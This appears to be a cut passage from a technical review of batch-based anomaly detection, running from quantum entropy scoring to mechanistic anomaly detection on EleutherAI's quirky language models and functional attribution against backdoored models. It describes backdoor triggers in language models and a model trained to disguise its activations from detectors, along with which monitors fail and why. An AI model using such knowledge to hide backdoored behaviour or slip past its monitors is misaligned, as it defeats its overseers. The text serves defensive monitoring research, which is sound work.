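D² averages 100 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of 14, and 109 for anomalous ones, with a standard deviation of 15. The AUROC is only about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 directions nearly hides the shift. If the operator knew the direction of the shift and measured only the distance from the trusted mean along it, the AUROC would be about 0.97.

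The batch's variance can reveal this direction. Within each half of the batch, the variance along the direction is 1. The gap between the halves adds ½ × ½ × 3², or 2.25, for a total of 3.25. The variance in every other direction is 1, so the batch varies most along the shifted direction, which is therefore its top principal component.

Whitening with the trusted covariance is essential here because, in raw activations, the direction of greatest variance may be one in which normal inputs vary a lot. After whitening, normal data have a variance of 1 in every direction, so any excess comes from something new in the batch.

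Chance also produces excess variance, so even with no anomalies, some direction in a batch of this size would have a measured variance of about 1.73. According to random matrix theory, finding a real shift with p features and n inputs requires the true variance along its direction to exceed 1 + √(p/n), which is 1.32 here. Below this threshold, the top direction of a large batch gives the operator almost no information about the shift. At a true variance of 3.25, the estimated direction is about 14 degrees from the true one, and the AUROC is about 0.96. With a batch of 100, the angle is about 42 degrees and the AUROC is roughly 0.8.

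The excess variance is ε(1 − ε)d² for an anomaly fraction ε and a shift d, so rare anomalies are harder to find. The table gives the smallest number of anomalies needed to exceed the threshold, again for 100 features and a shift of 3.

| Inputs in batch | Variance to exceed | Anomalies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1.32 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 113 |

The number needed grows roughly as √n, as it does for a test on the batch mean. The excess also disappears when almost the whole batch is anomalous, because the anomalies then vary no more among themselves than normal inputs do.

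### The quantum entropy score

Projecting every input onto the top direction would discard anomalies that differ in some other way. The quantum entropy score (QUE) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those with excess variance. Let λⱼ be the variance of the whitened batch in its j-th principal direction, and zⱼ an input's distance from the trusted mean along that direction. The score is

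τ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ² / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)),

where λ_max is the largest of the variances. The parameter α controls the weighting. At α = 0 all weights are equal, and the score is D² divided by the number of features. As α grows, the top direction takes nearly all the weight. At α = 4, a common choice, the top direction in the example has a weight of e⁴, or about 55 times that of each other direction. The AUROC is then about 0.96 if the batch's covariance is known exactly, and 0.95 if it comes from the 1,000 inputs.

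Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced the score in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They wanted weights that favour directions of high variance without ignoring the rest. Their weights maximise α times the weighted average variance plus an entropy term, which is larger when the weights are more even. The matrix version of this entropy is called quantum entropy because physicists use it to describe quantum states. The solution is a matrix exponential, which gives a direction with variance λⱼ a weight proportional to exp(αλⱼ).

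In their experiments, Dong and colleagues divide α by the largest variance without first subtracting 1 from that variance. At α = 4, this gives the top direction in the example only 16 times the weight of the others, so the same α can have different effects in different implementations.

The two versions also measure distance from different points. Dong and colleagues use the batch mean, which works if outliers are a small minority. In the example, the batch mean lies halfway between the normal and anomalous inputs, so both groups are equally far from it along the shifted direction, and the AUROC for that distance would be 0.5. The language-model version avoids this problem by measuring from the trusted mean.

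### From poisoned training data to test batches

EleutherAI based its version on SPECTRE, a defence against backdoor attacks. In such an attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data. Each example contains a trigger, such as a coloured pixel, and has a label the attacker chose. The trained model works normally unless an input contains the trigger.

An earlier defence, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), treats the training examples with a given label as a large clean group and a small poisoned one. It uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the examples vary most. This can expose the poisoned group if the groups' means are far apart relative to their variance. But it can miss the poisoned group if the means differ in a direction where clean examples vary little and other directions have far more variance. SPECTRE therefore whitens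 the data before looking for the poisoned examples, then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

SPECTRE has no trusted set, so it must estimate the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated data, using estimators that resist a small share of outliers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point out that, unlike in SPECTRE's setting, they have trusted data and anomalies aren't rare. They can therefore whiten with the trusted covariance directly. EleutherAI credits this change to Eric Jenner, although Dong and colleagues had already suggested using a clean dataset for whitening when one is available.

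Dong and colleagues tested QUE on words and images. In one experiment, the normal data were word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) from a section of a Sherlock Holmes novel, and the outliers came from Wikipedia articles. They computed the covariance for whitening from another section of the novel. In a second experiment, the outliers were about 500 photographs with artificial dead pixels among about 4,500 unaltered ones. In both experiments, and on artificial data, QUE had a higher AUROC than plain distance or projection onto the top direction, for a wide range of α.

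### When anomalies differ in many ways

A batch helps only if the anomalies have something in common. Suppose the 500 anomalies in the example are divided among 50 unrelated directions, with ten shifted by 3 in each. The variance along each direction is now 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 9, or about 1.09, well below the threshold of 1.32. The AUROC of D² is still 0.67, because D² treats all directions alike. The top direction of the batch comes mostly from sampling noise, so projecting onto it ranks the inputs little better than chance. QUE with α = 4 does worse than D², since it gives large weights to directions that stand out only by luck.

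It would take about 12,600 inputs for a variance of 1.09 to exceed the threshold. Even then, this kind of weighting would help little, because an operator who knew exactly which 50 directions to use, and ignored the other 50, would raise the AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.72.

EleutherAI makes the same argument in terms of a system's "modes" of operation. If a system can fail in only a few ways, a batch of its outputs may contain many examples of each. If there are more ways to fail than anomalous examples, every anomaly may be of a different type, in which case the rest of the batch doesn't help detect it.

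Dong and colleagues' experiments on artificial data support QUE for several strong groups of anomalies, but not for many weak ones. The advantage of QUE over the top direction alone grew as Dong and colleagues added directions, but they also moved the outliers further from the mean, in proportion to the square root of the number of directions, so each group still added substantial variance. In the example above, the shift stays at 3. They also found that the best α on the artificial data fell as the number of directions rose, and an operator usually won't know that number.

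### Likelihood ratios and mixtures

The detector from the X-ray example, which compares a bell curve fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the test batch, also works with many features. Taking logarithms and leaving out a constant that is the same for every input, its score is

½(D²_T(x) − D²_B(x)),

where D²_T uses the mean and covariance of the trusted data and D²_B those of the batch. An input scores high if it is far from the trusted data but fits the batch well.

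The table compares this score with the others on the batch whose anomalies share one direction. We treat the trusted mean and covariance as known exactly and use large-sample approximations for the last column.

| Score | AUROC, batch covariance known | AUROC, estimated from 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Distance along the top direction | 0.97 | 0.96 |
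| Quantum entropy, α = 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The likelihood ratio does best when the covariances are known exactly, partly because, as with the X-rays, it also uses which side the anomalies lie on. But 100 features have 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate, and the errors add noise to the score. These errors affect the quantum entropy score less because most of its weight is on a single direction.

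When a dataset has fewer inputs than features, its covariance matrix cannot be inverted. Johnston and colleagues had this problem, so they first projected their data onto the directions in which the trusted data varied. This makes the inversion possible, but the method can no longer detect an anomaly that differs only in a discarded direction.

Harmless changes in the test data make all these scores less accurate. Suppose the normal inputs in the batch vary more than the trusted ones in some way unrelated to the anomalies, which raises the variance in another direction to 5. That direction now has the highest variance, ahead of the anomalous direction at 3.25, and projecting onto it gives an AUROC of 0.5. The likelihood ratio also gives higher scores to normal inputs that are extreme in this harmless direction.

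A Gaussian mixture model is meant to explicitly separate the normal inputs in the batch from the anomalies. In Johnston and colleagues' version, one bell curve starts from the trusted data and the other from the test data. The method then alternates between computing the probability that each test input belongs to each curve and refitting the curves using those probabilities as weights. In the example, an ideal fit, with one curve for the normal inputs and one for the anomalies, would give an AUROC of about 0.98.

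However, the two curves need not match "normal" and "anomalous". If the batch also contains easy and hard questions, or questions with true and false answers, the curves may separate those groups instead. EleutherAI's plots of language-model activations include strong clusters that match none of the categories its researchers had labelled. Johnston and colleagues found that, for one language model, the mixture did worse on average than the simpler likelihood ratio.

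### Learning to use the batch

Some transductive detectors rely on most of the batch being normal. Researchers call them zero-shot because they receive no trusted normal examples of the new kind of input.

The simplest version of Li and colleagues' approach only centres and rescales the batch. To make better use of the batch, they also train a network, using a method called adaptive centered representations (ACR). The network has batch normalization layers and is trained on many related datasets. In each training task, about 80% of the data come from one dataset and count as normal, while the rest come from other datasets and count as anomalies. In one version, the network learns to place normal inputs near a fixed centre and anomalies far from it, whichever dataset is the normal one. At test time, an input's anomaly score is its distance from the centre.

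Li and colleagues prove that the average loss on a new dataset exceeds the average training loss by at most a constant times the total variation distance between the two datasets' normalized features. The proof assumes batches large enough for their means and variances to be nearly constant. They argue that the distance should be small because normalization gives both sets of features the same mean and variance, but they leave a formal bound on it to future work.

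The table gives AUROCs at different anomaly fractions. CIFAR-100-C is a noisy version of the CIFAR-100 photographs, and OrganA contains medical images of body organs. In each test, one class was normal and the others were anomalous. CLIP-AD compares each image with text descriptions, using a network trained on images and captions.

| Method | Noisy photographs, 1% | Noisy photographs, 20% | Organs, 1% | Organs, 10% |
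|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR, distance from a centre | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.790 | 0.763 |
| CLIP-AD | 0.823 | 0.826 | 0.526 | 0.515 |
| ResNet, training statistics | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.542 | 0.532 |
| ResNet, batch statistics | 0.625 | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.529 |

ACR lost at most three points as anomalies became more common. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to noisier batch statistics when fewer inputs are normal. They tested batches with up to 20% anomalies, far below the 50% at which the assumption that most inputs are normal fails.

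The two ResNet rows come closest to isolating the effect of the batch, because they differ only in the statistics that the normalization layers use. Switching to the batch's own statistics made detection much worse for anomalous photographs and made almost no difference for the organs, so using the batch doesn't automatically help. ACR's advantage comes from the batch itself, from training a network to use it, and from having related datasets to train on.

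ACR also works on tables of data, where no network like CLIP is available. Li and colleagues trained detectors on network traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on traffic from 2014 and 2015. With 1% anomalies, ten conventional detectors had AUROCs between 0.19 and 0.50. Many did worse than chance because, as Li and colleagues explain, attackers adapt their traffic to look normal. Two versions of ACR reached 0.62, which is clearly better but still far from reliable. With 20% anomalies, one version still reached 0.62 and the other fell to 0.59.

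### Comparing test images with each other

Factories often want to find small defects in many pictures of the same product. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MuSc*, score each picture by comparing its parts with those of the others, without training on normal products. A pretrained network converts each image into features for a grid of patches. The score of a patch comes from three steps:

1. In every other test image, find the most similar patch and record its distance.
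2. Sort these distances and keep the smallest 30%.
3. Average them.

A normal patch, such as a piece of plain bottle rim, has close matches in many other images, but a crack usually doesn't, because even cracks of the same type differ in shape. The highest patch score becomes the image's score, and a final step averages it with the scores of the two or three most similar images (eight or nine on a second dataset).

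Averaging only the smallest 30% of the distances makes the score less sensitive to harmless variety among products. On MVTec AD, which covers 15 types of industrial objects and textures, this gave an image-level AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.950 for averaging all the distances and 0.968 for using only the smallest one.

The next table compares image-level AUROCs for methods that use different reference data. VisA is a second industrial dataset. WinCLIP compares parts of an image with text descriptions, and PatchCore compares image patches with stored patches from normal images.

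| Method | Reference data | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | Text descriptions | 0.918 | 0.781 |
| ACR | Test batch, other product types in training | 0.858 | not reported |
| WinCLIP | Text and 4 normal images | 0.952 | 0.873 |
| MuSc | Unlabelled test images | 0.978 | 0.928 |
| PatchCore | Full normal training set | 0.996 | not reported |

The unlabelled test images helped more than text descriptions or four normal images, but less than a full trusted set. Adding a few normal images to MuSc did not significantly improve its results, which Li, Huang and colleagues attribute to the large amount of normal material already in the batch.

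ACR was worse than WinCLIP at detecting defective images but better at locating the defects. Its pixel-level AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.851 for WinCLIP and 0.973 for MuSc. To locate defects, ACR compares patches from the same position in different images. MuSc can match a patch to patches at any position, so it should depend less on how the products are aligned.

These test sets contain many defective images, but about 97.3% of the pixels in MVTec AD's test images and 99.5% in VisA's are normal. For a method that compares patches, the anomaly fraction is therefore below 3%. Li, Huang and colleagues' main experiments don't vary this fraction, so they can't show how many anomalies the method tolerates.

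They did vary the batch size, by splitting each test set into two or three parts and scoring each part separately.

| Dataset | Images per batch | AUROC over images |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 42–167 | 0.978 |
| MVTec AD | 21–84 | 0.971 |
| MVTec AD | 14–56 | 0.967 |
| VisA | 150–200 | 0.928 |
| VisA | 75–100 | 0.925 |
| VisA | 50–67 | 0.923 |

A few dozen pictures of the same product were thus nearly as useful as a few hundred. MuSc needs far fewer inputs than the quantum entropy score needs to find a weak shift among 100 features, because each picture supplies hundreds of patches, most of them normal, and MuSc doesn't have to learn what the anomalies have in common.

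*MuSc* has had several successors. *MuSc-V2* (2025) extends mutual scoring to 3D data and to combined 2D and 3D data. *Bridge Feature Matching and Cross-Modal Alignment with Mutual-filtering for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) combines comparisons within a batch with text descriptions, partly because the unlabelled reference images may themselves contain anomalies. This paper lists MuSc as needing the entire test set and ACR as using 16 images, but the results for split test sets show that MuSc also works on smaller batches.

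Medical scans are harder to divide into patches because they are three-dimensional. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* represents each scan as a set of local features and scores them almost exactly as MuSc does. It then maps the scores back to their positions in the scan, so a doctor can see which patient has a suspected abnormality and where it is.

### The same defect in many images

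Mutual scoring fails when the same defect occurs in many pictures. Suppose a faulty mould leaves an identical dent in 31 of 101 bottles. Each dent has a close match in 30 of the other 100 pictures, and MuSc averages exactly the distances to those 30 matches, so the dents look normal. If only 11 bottles have the dent, a third of the averaged distances are still close to zero, which lowers the score by about a third.

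*Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) calls these "consistent anomalies" and describes a remedy, CoDeGraph. CoDeGraph looks for groups of images that share suspicious patterns and excludes those patterns from the comparison. It has to distinguish a repeated defect from a rare but normal variant of the product, which would also appear in only some of the images.

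*SubspaceAD* (2026) fits a small number of principal directions to all the patches in the test set and scores each patch by how poorly these directions reconstruct it. The method assumes that most patches are normal, so the leading directions should describe normal variation and reconstruct rare, unrelated defects poorly. But if the same defect appeared often enough to produce its own leading direction, it would be reconstructed well and get a low score.

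The quantum entropy score does the opposite, counting a large distance along the leading directions as a sign of an anomaly. This works because whitening with trusted data has already removed the normal variation. A dent in 31 bottles is then easier to find than a dent in one, because the repeated dents add variance that the trusted bottles lack. Without a trusted set, the repeated dent would look like part of the design.

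## Did batch statistics help detect language models that answer by a faulty rule?

A neural network can give an ordinary answer for an abnormal reason. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that may label a picture "aeroplane" because of the normal features of an aeroplane, or because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with that label. The output is the same in both cases, so one can't distinguish them by checking it.

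In 2022, Paul Christiano introduced the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, which is to flag outputs that come from unusual internal processing. A detector has to find that the processing differs from that of trusted inputs, but it doesn't have to explain the processing. Johnston and colleagues want to help people who supervise capable language models, which may respond to cues that their supervisors don't know about. The supervisors could investigate the flagged answers or leave them out of training.

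EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports better results from methods that evaluate entire batches of test data than from methods that consider one test point at a time. The batch methods here are transductive, meaning they use the whole batch to score each input rather than to give a single verdict on the batch.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

The experiments use "quirky" language models, which EleutherAI trained to answer questions in two ways. The model should answer as accurately as it can when the prompt contains the name Alice, and follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model judges whether a sum is correct, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true answer. Bob therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. Both characters reject 12 + 14 = 50, so Bob's answers are sometimes correct.

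In the first version of the experiment, from 2023, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But it could have done this by detecting the word "Alice", not how the model answered. EleutherAI therefore created 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contains only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind. A good detector therefore has to tolerate differences in name, content and difficulty between trusted questions and normal test questions. The change made detection harder on several tasks.

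The tasks include five kinds of arithmetic, judging which hemisphere a city is in and whether its population exceeds a given number, and classifying the sentiment of a text as positive or negative. They also include deciding whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference) and answering science questions (SciQ). For each task, Johnston and colleagues trained separate copies of two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

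### Features and scores

Most of the detectors use the model's activations, but some use attribution features, which estimate how much each part of the model contributes to its answer. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, the researchers estimate how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head produced its average output instead. Rerunning the model for every head would be slow, so they multiply the change in the head's output by the gradient of the preference with respect to that output. They reasoned that some component might switch the model between Alice's answer and Bob's, and that its effect would be unusual on Bob's questions. Probe features apply a similar idea to a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from one layer's activations.

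Local outlier factor is a per-input score that compares how densely trusted points surround an input with how densely they surround its nearest trusted neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher one means the input is isolated. Suppose the trusted data form two clusters and a new input lies halfway between them. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero because it lies at the overall mean, but its local outlier factor is high because no trusted data are nearby.

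### The published averages

The table gives the average AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report.

| Score and features | Uses the test batch | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy, activations | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio, activations | Yes | 0.828 | not reported |
| Gaussian mixture, activations | Yes | 0.778 | not reported |
| Local outlier factor, probe features | No | 0.852 | 0.737 |
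| Local outlier factor, attribution features | No | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |

On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.936, well above the best per-input detector at 0.852. But the other two batch-based scores did worse than local outlier factor with any of the three kinds of features. On Llama, quantum entropy's lead was smaller, at 0.791 to 0.762.

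Quantum entropy's average of 0.936 covers nine tasks, while the probe features' average of 0.852 covers those nine plus squaring, where the probe detector scored 0.976. Without squaring, the probe detector averages 0.838, so quantum entropy's lead is slightly larger than the table shows.

The mixture's low average is also misleading, because the mixture has no results for multiplication or modular addition, two tasks on which the likelihood ratio scored 1.000 in its best layer. On the seven tasks that both methods cover, their best layers average nearly the same, 0.803 and 0.805.

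### Layers matter as much as batches

A detector can use the activations of one layer or combine its scores across several layers. Quantum entropy's 0.936 comes from combined scores, but the likelihood ratio and the mixture have results only for single layers. The next table shows the two cases separately for Mistral's activations. Each figure is an average of EleutherAI's per-task results over the same nine tasks.

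| Score | Uses the test batch | Average single layer | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.806 | 0.936 |
| Likelihood ratio | Yes | 0.750 | not reported |
| Local outlier factor | No | 0.749 | 0.846 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.739 | 0.871 |

Combining layers raised the AUROC by 0.13 for both quantum entropy and Mahalanobis distance, twice the gap of 0.065 between them. The likelihood ratio barely beat the per-input scores in single layers, so access to the batch doesn't by itself improve detection much. Errors in the estimated covariances probably explain the likelihood ratio's weak performance.

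The later paper reports 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, lower than the combined figure of 0.871. It doesn't explain the difference, but its per-task tables list no combined Mahalanobis score for Mistral, so 0.816 probably describes a single layer. If so, comparing it with a combined score of 0.936 would exaggerate the benefit of the batch.

### Same features, with and without the batch

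Since quantum entropy is a reweighted Mahalanobis distance, comparing the two on the same features nearly isolates the batch's contribution. EleutherAI made five such comparisons on Mistral. The first row averages results over nine tasks, and the others over ten. "Layers joined" means the researchers combined the features of all layers into one list before scoring.

| Features | Mahalanobis distance | Quantum entropy | Local outlier factor |
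|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.846 |
| Attribution, layers joined | 0.755 | 0.791 | not reported |
| Attribution, principal components | 0.661 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.853 |
| Probe, layers joined | 0.837 | 0.864 | 0.840 |

Quantum entropy beat Mahalanobis distance in all five pairs, by 0.012 to 0.179, which is the best evidence in these experiments that the batch helps. But the largest gain came on features poorly suited to Mahalanobis distance, and local outlier factor, which doesn't use the batch, beat quantum entropy on those features. On probe features, local outlier factor came within 0.03 of quantum entropy. The batch gave a sizeable advantage over both per-input scores only on plain activations.

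### Where the gain came from

The average also hides large differences between tasks. The next table, again from EleutherAI's results on Mistral, compares scores combined across layers. The last column gives the best per-input detector for each task, regardless of which features it uses.

| Task | Quantum entropy, activations | Mahalanobis distance, activations | Best per-input detector |
|---|---|---|---|
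| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| Language inference | 0.814 | 0.568 | 0.939 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.595 | 0.733 |

Mahalanobis distance already had a perfect score, to three decimal places, on five of the nine tasks, so using the batch could not improve detection there. The sentiment and language inference tasks account for over 90% of the difference between the first two columns.

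For hemisphere questions, the size of the gain depends on the comparison. Quantum entropy scored 1.000, much higher than the 0.846 of local outlier factor with the same activations. Johnston and colleagues also report 0.952 for the best probe-based detector. The gain is only 0.012 over the combined Mahalanobis score of 0.988 in the earlier update.

The case for using the batch is strongest on sentiment. Quantum entropy reached 0.975, while no per-input detector with combined scores exceeded 0.760. Quantum entropy reached that score only by using many layers, and its average for a single layer was 0.746. EleutherAI's plots of the sentiment activations show no visible separation between normal and anomalous questions at layer 16, and only a little at layer 28.

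In language inference, the choice of features mattered more than the use of the batch. Using the batch raised the AUROC on activations from 0.568 to 0.814, but local outlier factor on attribution features reached 0.939 without the batch. Quantum entropy, which uses the batch, scored 0.960 on similar attribution features, an improvement of only about 0.02.

Choosing the best per-input detector for each task would give an average of 0.937 over the nine tasks, about the same as quantum entropy on activations. Choosing the best batch-based detector for each task would give 0.953. In practice, an operator has no labelled anomalies to guide these choices, so it is useful that quantum entropy with one kind of feature did well on most tasks on Mistral.

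### Why SciQ was so hard

SciQ has an extreme, unintended label shift. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the questions in the trusted set but "false" for over 99% of those in the test set. The normal test questions therefore differ greatly from the trusted ones for a reason unrelated to Bob.

This shift can even make Bob look more normal than Alice. On hard questions where the two disagree, Alice nearly always answers "false" and Bob "true", and almost all the trusted answers are also "true". A detector that responds mainly to the answer will therefore score Alice as more anomalous than Bob. This probably explains why one local outlier factor detector with probe features had an AUROC of only 0.079 on these questions.

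With activations, batch statistics helped a great deal on the same questions, raising the AUROC from 0.419 for Mahalanobis distance to 0.881 for quantum entropy. When Alice and Bob agreed, however, quantum entropy scored only 0.539. Its AUROC over the whole test set was 0.637, too low to be of much use.

Label shift alone doesn't make detection impossible. In the population task, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy normal questions and none of the hard ones, yet both quantum entropy and Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 on Mistral. EleutherAI's plots suggest why. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and the second direction separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. The anomalies thus differed from normal questions along a separate direction, and more strongly than the hard questions differed from the easy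 ones.

### Weaker results on Llama

On Llama, quantum entropy scored 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks. On the other five, it scored 0.789 for sentiment, 0.622 for hemisphere, 0.571 for language inference, 0.538 for population and 0.386 for SciQ. Its lead over local outlier factor on activations comes entirely from sentiment, where local outlier factor scored 0.488. The two methods' averages across the other nine tasks differ by about 0.001.

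Some of the low scores may have occurred because the model never used the faulty rule, which left little to detect. Johnston and colleagues measured each model's "quirkiness" by asking the same question with both kinds of name and checking whether the answers fitted the right character. They report that Llama didn't learn to behave differently for Alice and Bob on the hard questions in SciQ, hemisphere or language inference.

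The paper says it excludes combinations of model and task that show no anomalous behaviour, but its Llama averages match the mean of all ten tasks. Without the three failed tasks, quantum entropy averages 0.904 and Mahalanobis distance 0.857. Quantum entropy's advantage is then about 0.05, close to its advantage on Mistral, and still comes mostly from sentiment.

### Did the detectors find the faulty rule?

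On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.964 when Alice and Bob would give different answers and 0.926 when they would give the same one. The detector therefore did more than find wrong answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires.

But the detectors may have been responding to names rather than to the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn the quirky behaviour, yet quantum entropy and Mahalanobis distance both separated Alice's questions from Bob's perfectly on that task. If the model barely used the faulty rule, the detectors must have responded mostly to something else, perhaps the kind of name in the prompt. Using many names makes this shortcut harder, but training still teaches the model to treat the names as two groups. In realistic cases, the cue that triggers unusual behaviour may be much subtler than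 a name.

The detectors also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on activations had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues found that success depended closely on how far apart the two groups of activations were, measured as the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance. Mahalanobis distance never did well when this ratio was below 0.01 and rarely failed when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the main exception.

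### One faulty rule and many anomalies

The test sets also suited batch methods in two ways. Anomalies were common, and they were all of one kind.

Johnston and colleagues don't give an exact anomaly fraction, but it was probably near a half, because they selected hard questions by the same threshold for both kinds of name. A fraction near a half is the best case for quantum entropy. If the anomalies all shift by the same amount in one direction, they add about 25 times more variance at this fraction than at 1%. The experiments don't show whether quantum entropy would still beat Mahalanobis distance at 1%.

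Bob always uses the same strategy, which plausibly counts as a single anomalous mode. The results therefore fit EleutherAI's conjecture that a batch helps when there are few anomalous modes, but the experiments can't confirm it because each model had only one faulty rule. A better test would train one model on dozens of characters with different faulty rules and see whether the advantage of using a batch shrinks as the number of rules grows.

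### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues take a different approach in their 2026 paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Instead of looking at activations, they ask whether trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. They do this by changing the model's weights slightly and observing which outputs change together:

1. Start from the trained weights and take one or two thousand small random steps. Each step also follows the gradient of the loss on trusted data, and a pull towards the original weights keeps the model close to where it started.
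2. At every step, record the model's loss on each trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's answer, so no correct answer is necessary.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results.

If the model handles two inputs by the same internal process, a change that disrupts one should disrupt the other, so their losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation between an input's losses and those of other inputs therefore suggests an anomaly. The basic form of this method scores each input individually.

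Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must rely on weight changes that barely affect normal performance, or ordinary testing would reveal it. They checked this in a small network of about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in each direction. For images with the backdoor trigger, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions.

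The trusted set can be small. In one backdoor experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

### Does functional attribution gain from a batch?

Keenan and colleagues also tested a transductive version on images. It computes the correlations between all pairs of trusted and test inputs, then uses them to place the inputs on a map where similar ones lie close together. An input's score is its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted inputs.

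They measured success with the defence effectiveness rating, which is

½(1 + fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy),

where neither fall counts as less than zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. The table gives averages over six or seven kinds of backdoor attack, when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. The middle column takes the best of three per-input versions for each dataset.

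| Images | Best per-input version | With the test batch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.940 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.914 | 0.965 |

Across all 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the batch version averaged 0.972, compared with 0.928 for the best single per-input version and 0.833 for the best earlier defence. But against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the batch version did worse than the best per-input version on three of the four datasets.

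When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the ratings were 0.70 with the batch and 0.63 without it. These results don't show how well rare anomalies in a test batch can be detected, because the 0.1% refers to the training data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 4,500 of the 9,500 images (47%) contained the trigger.

Besides their access to the batch, the two versions also differ in method. One averages correlations, while the other builds a map, uses only the nearest neighbours, and treats inputs with the same predicted class as infinitely far apart before building the map. A cleaner test would build the same map from the trusted images and one test image at a time. Keenan and colleagues attribute part of the gain to anomalies that share internal mechanisms and so form clusters, which is close to EleutherAI's conjecture. They add that the benefit will depend on how far the anomalies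 share mechanisms.

Using the batch had mixed effects on detecting images from outside the training distribution. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.904 to 0.939 for images very different from the training data but fell from 0.865 to 0.852 for similar ones. For CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.811 to 0.862 for very different images and fell from 0.797 to 0.769 for similar ones.

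### Language models without a batch

For backdoored language models, Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs only for the per-input version. In the simplest case, a deployment tag in the prompt made the model reply with a hostile sentence. In a harder case, the trigger was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active.

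| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These test sets contained equal numbers of normal and triggered prompts, but the scoring did not use that proportion. On Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution detected the tag with an AUROC between 0.987 and 0.992, depending on the length of the backdoor training. Batch statistics could improve little on per-input results this close to perfect. However, all three backdoors produce the same conspicuous reply, whereas Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false".

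Keenan and colleagues tried one of the quirky tasks, addition. They used only Alice's additions as the trusted set, and the batch version separated Bob's from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. The test questions were no harder than those used in training, and the only names were Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's detectors had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition with harder questions and unfamiliar names, both with and without the batch.

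## Which tasks gain from comparing many model outputs at once?

The detectors in the quirky-model experiments needed access to a model's activations or weights. Many operators can see only a model's text output, but they often have a lot of it. When a language model judges coding transcripts for cheating, reading several together may make each score more accurate. Other tasks use many outputs to reach one overall result rather than a score for each output, such as estimating how much of a collection is machine-written or testing whether a company serves the model it advertises.

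### Judging transcripts in groups

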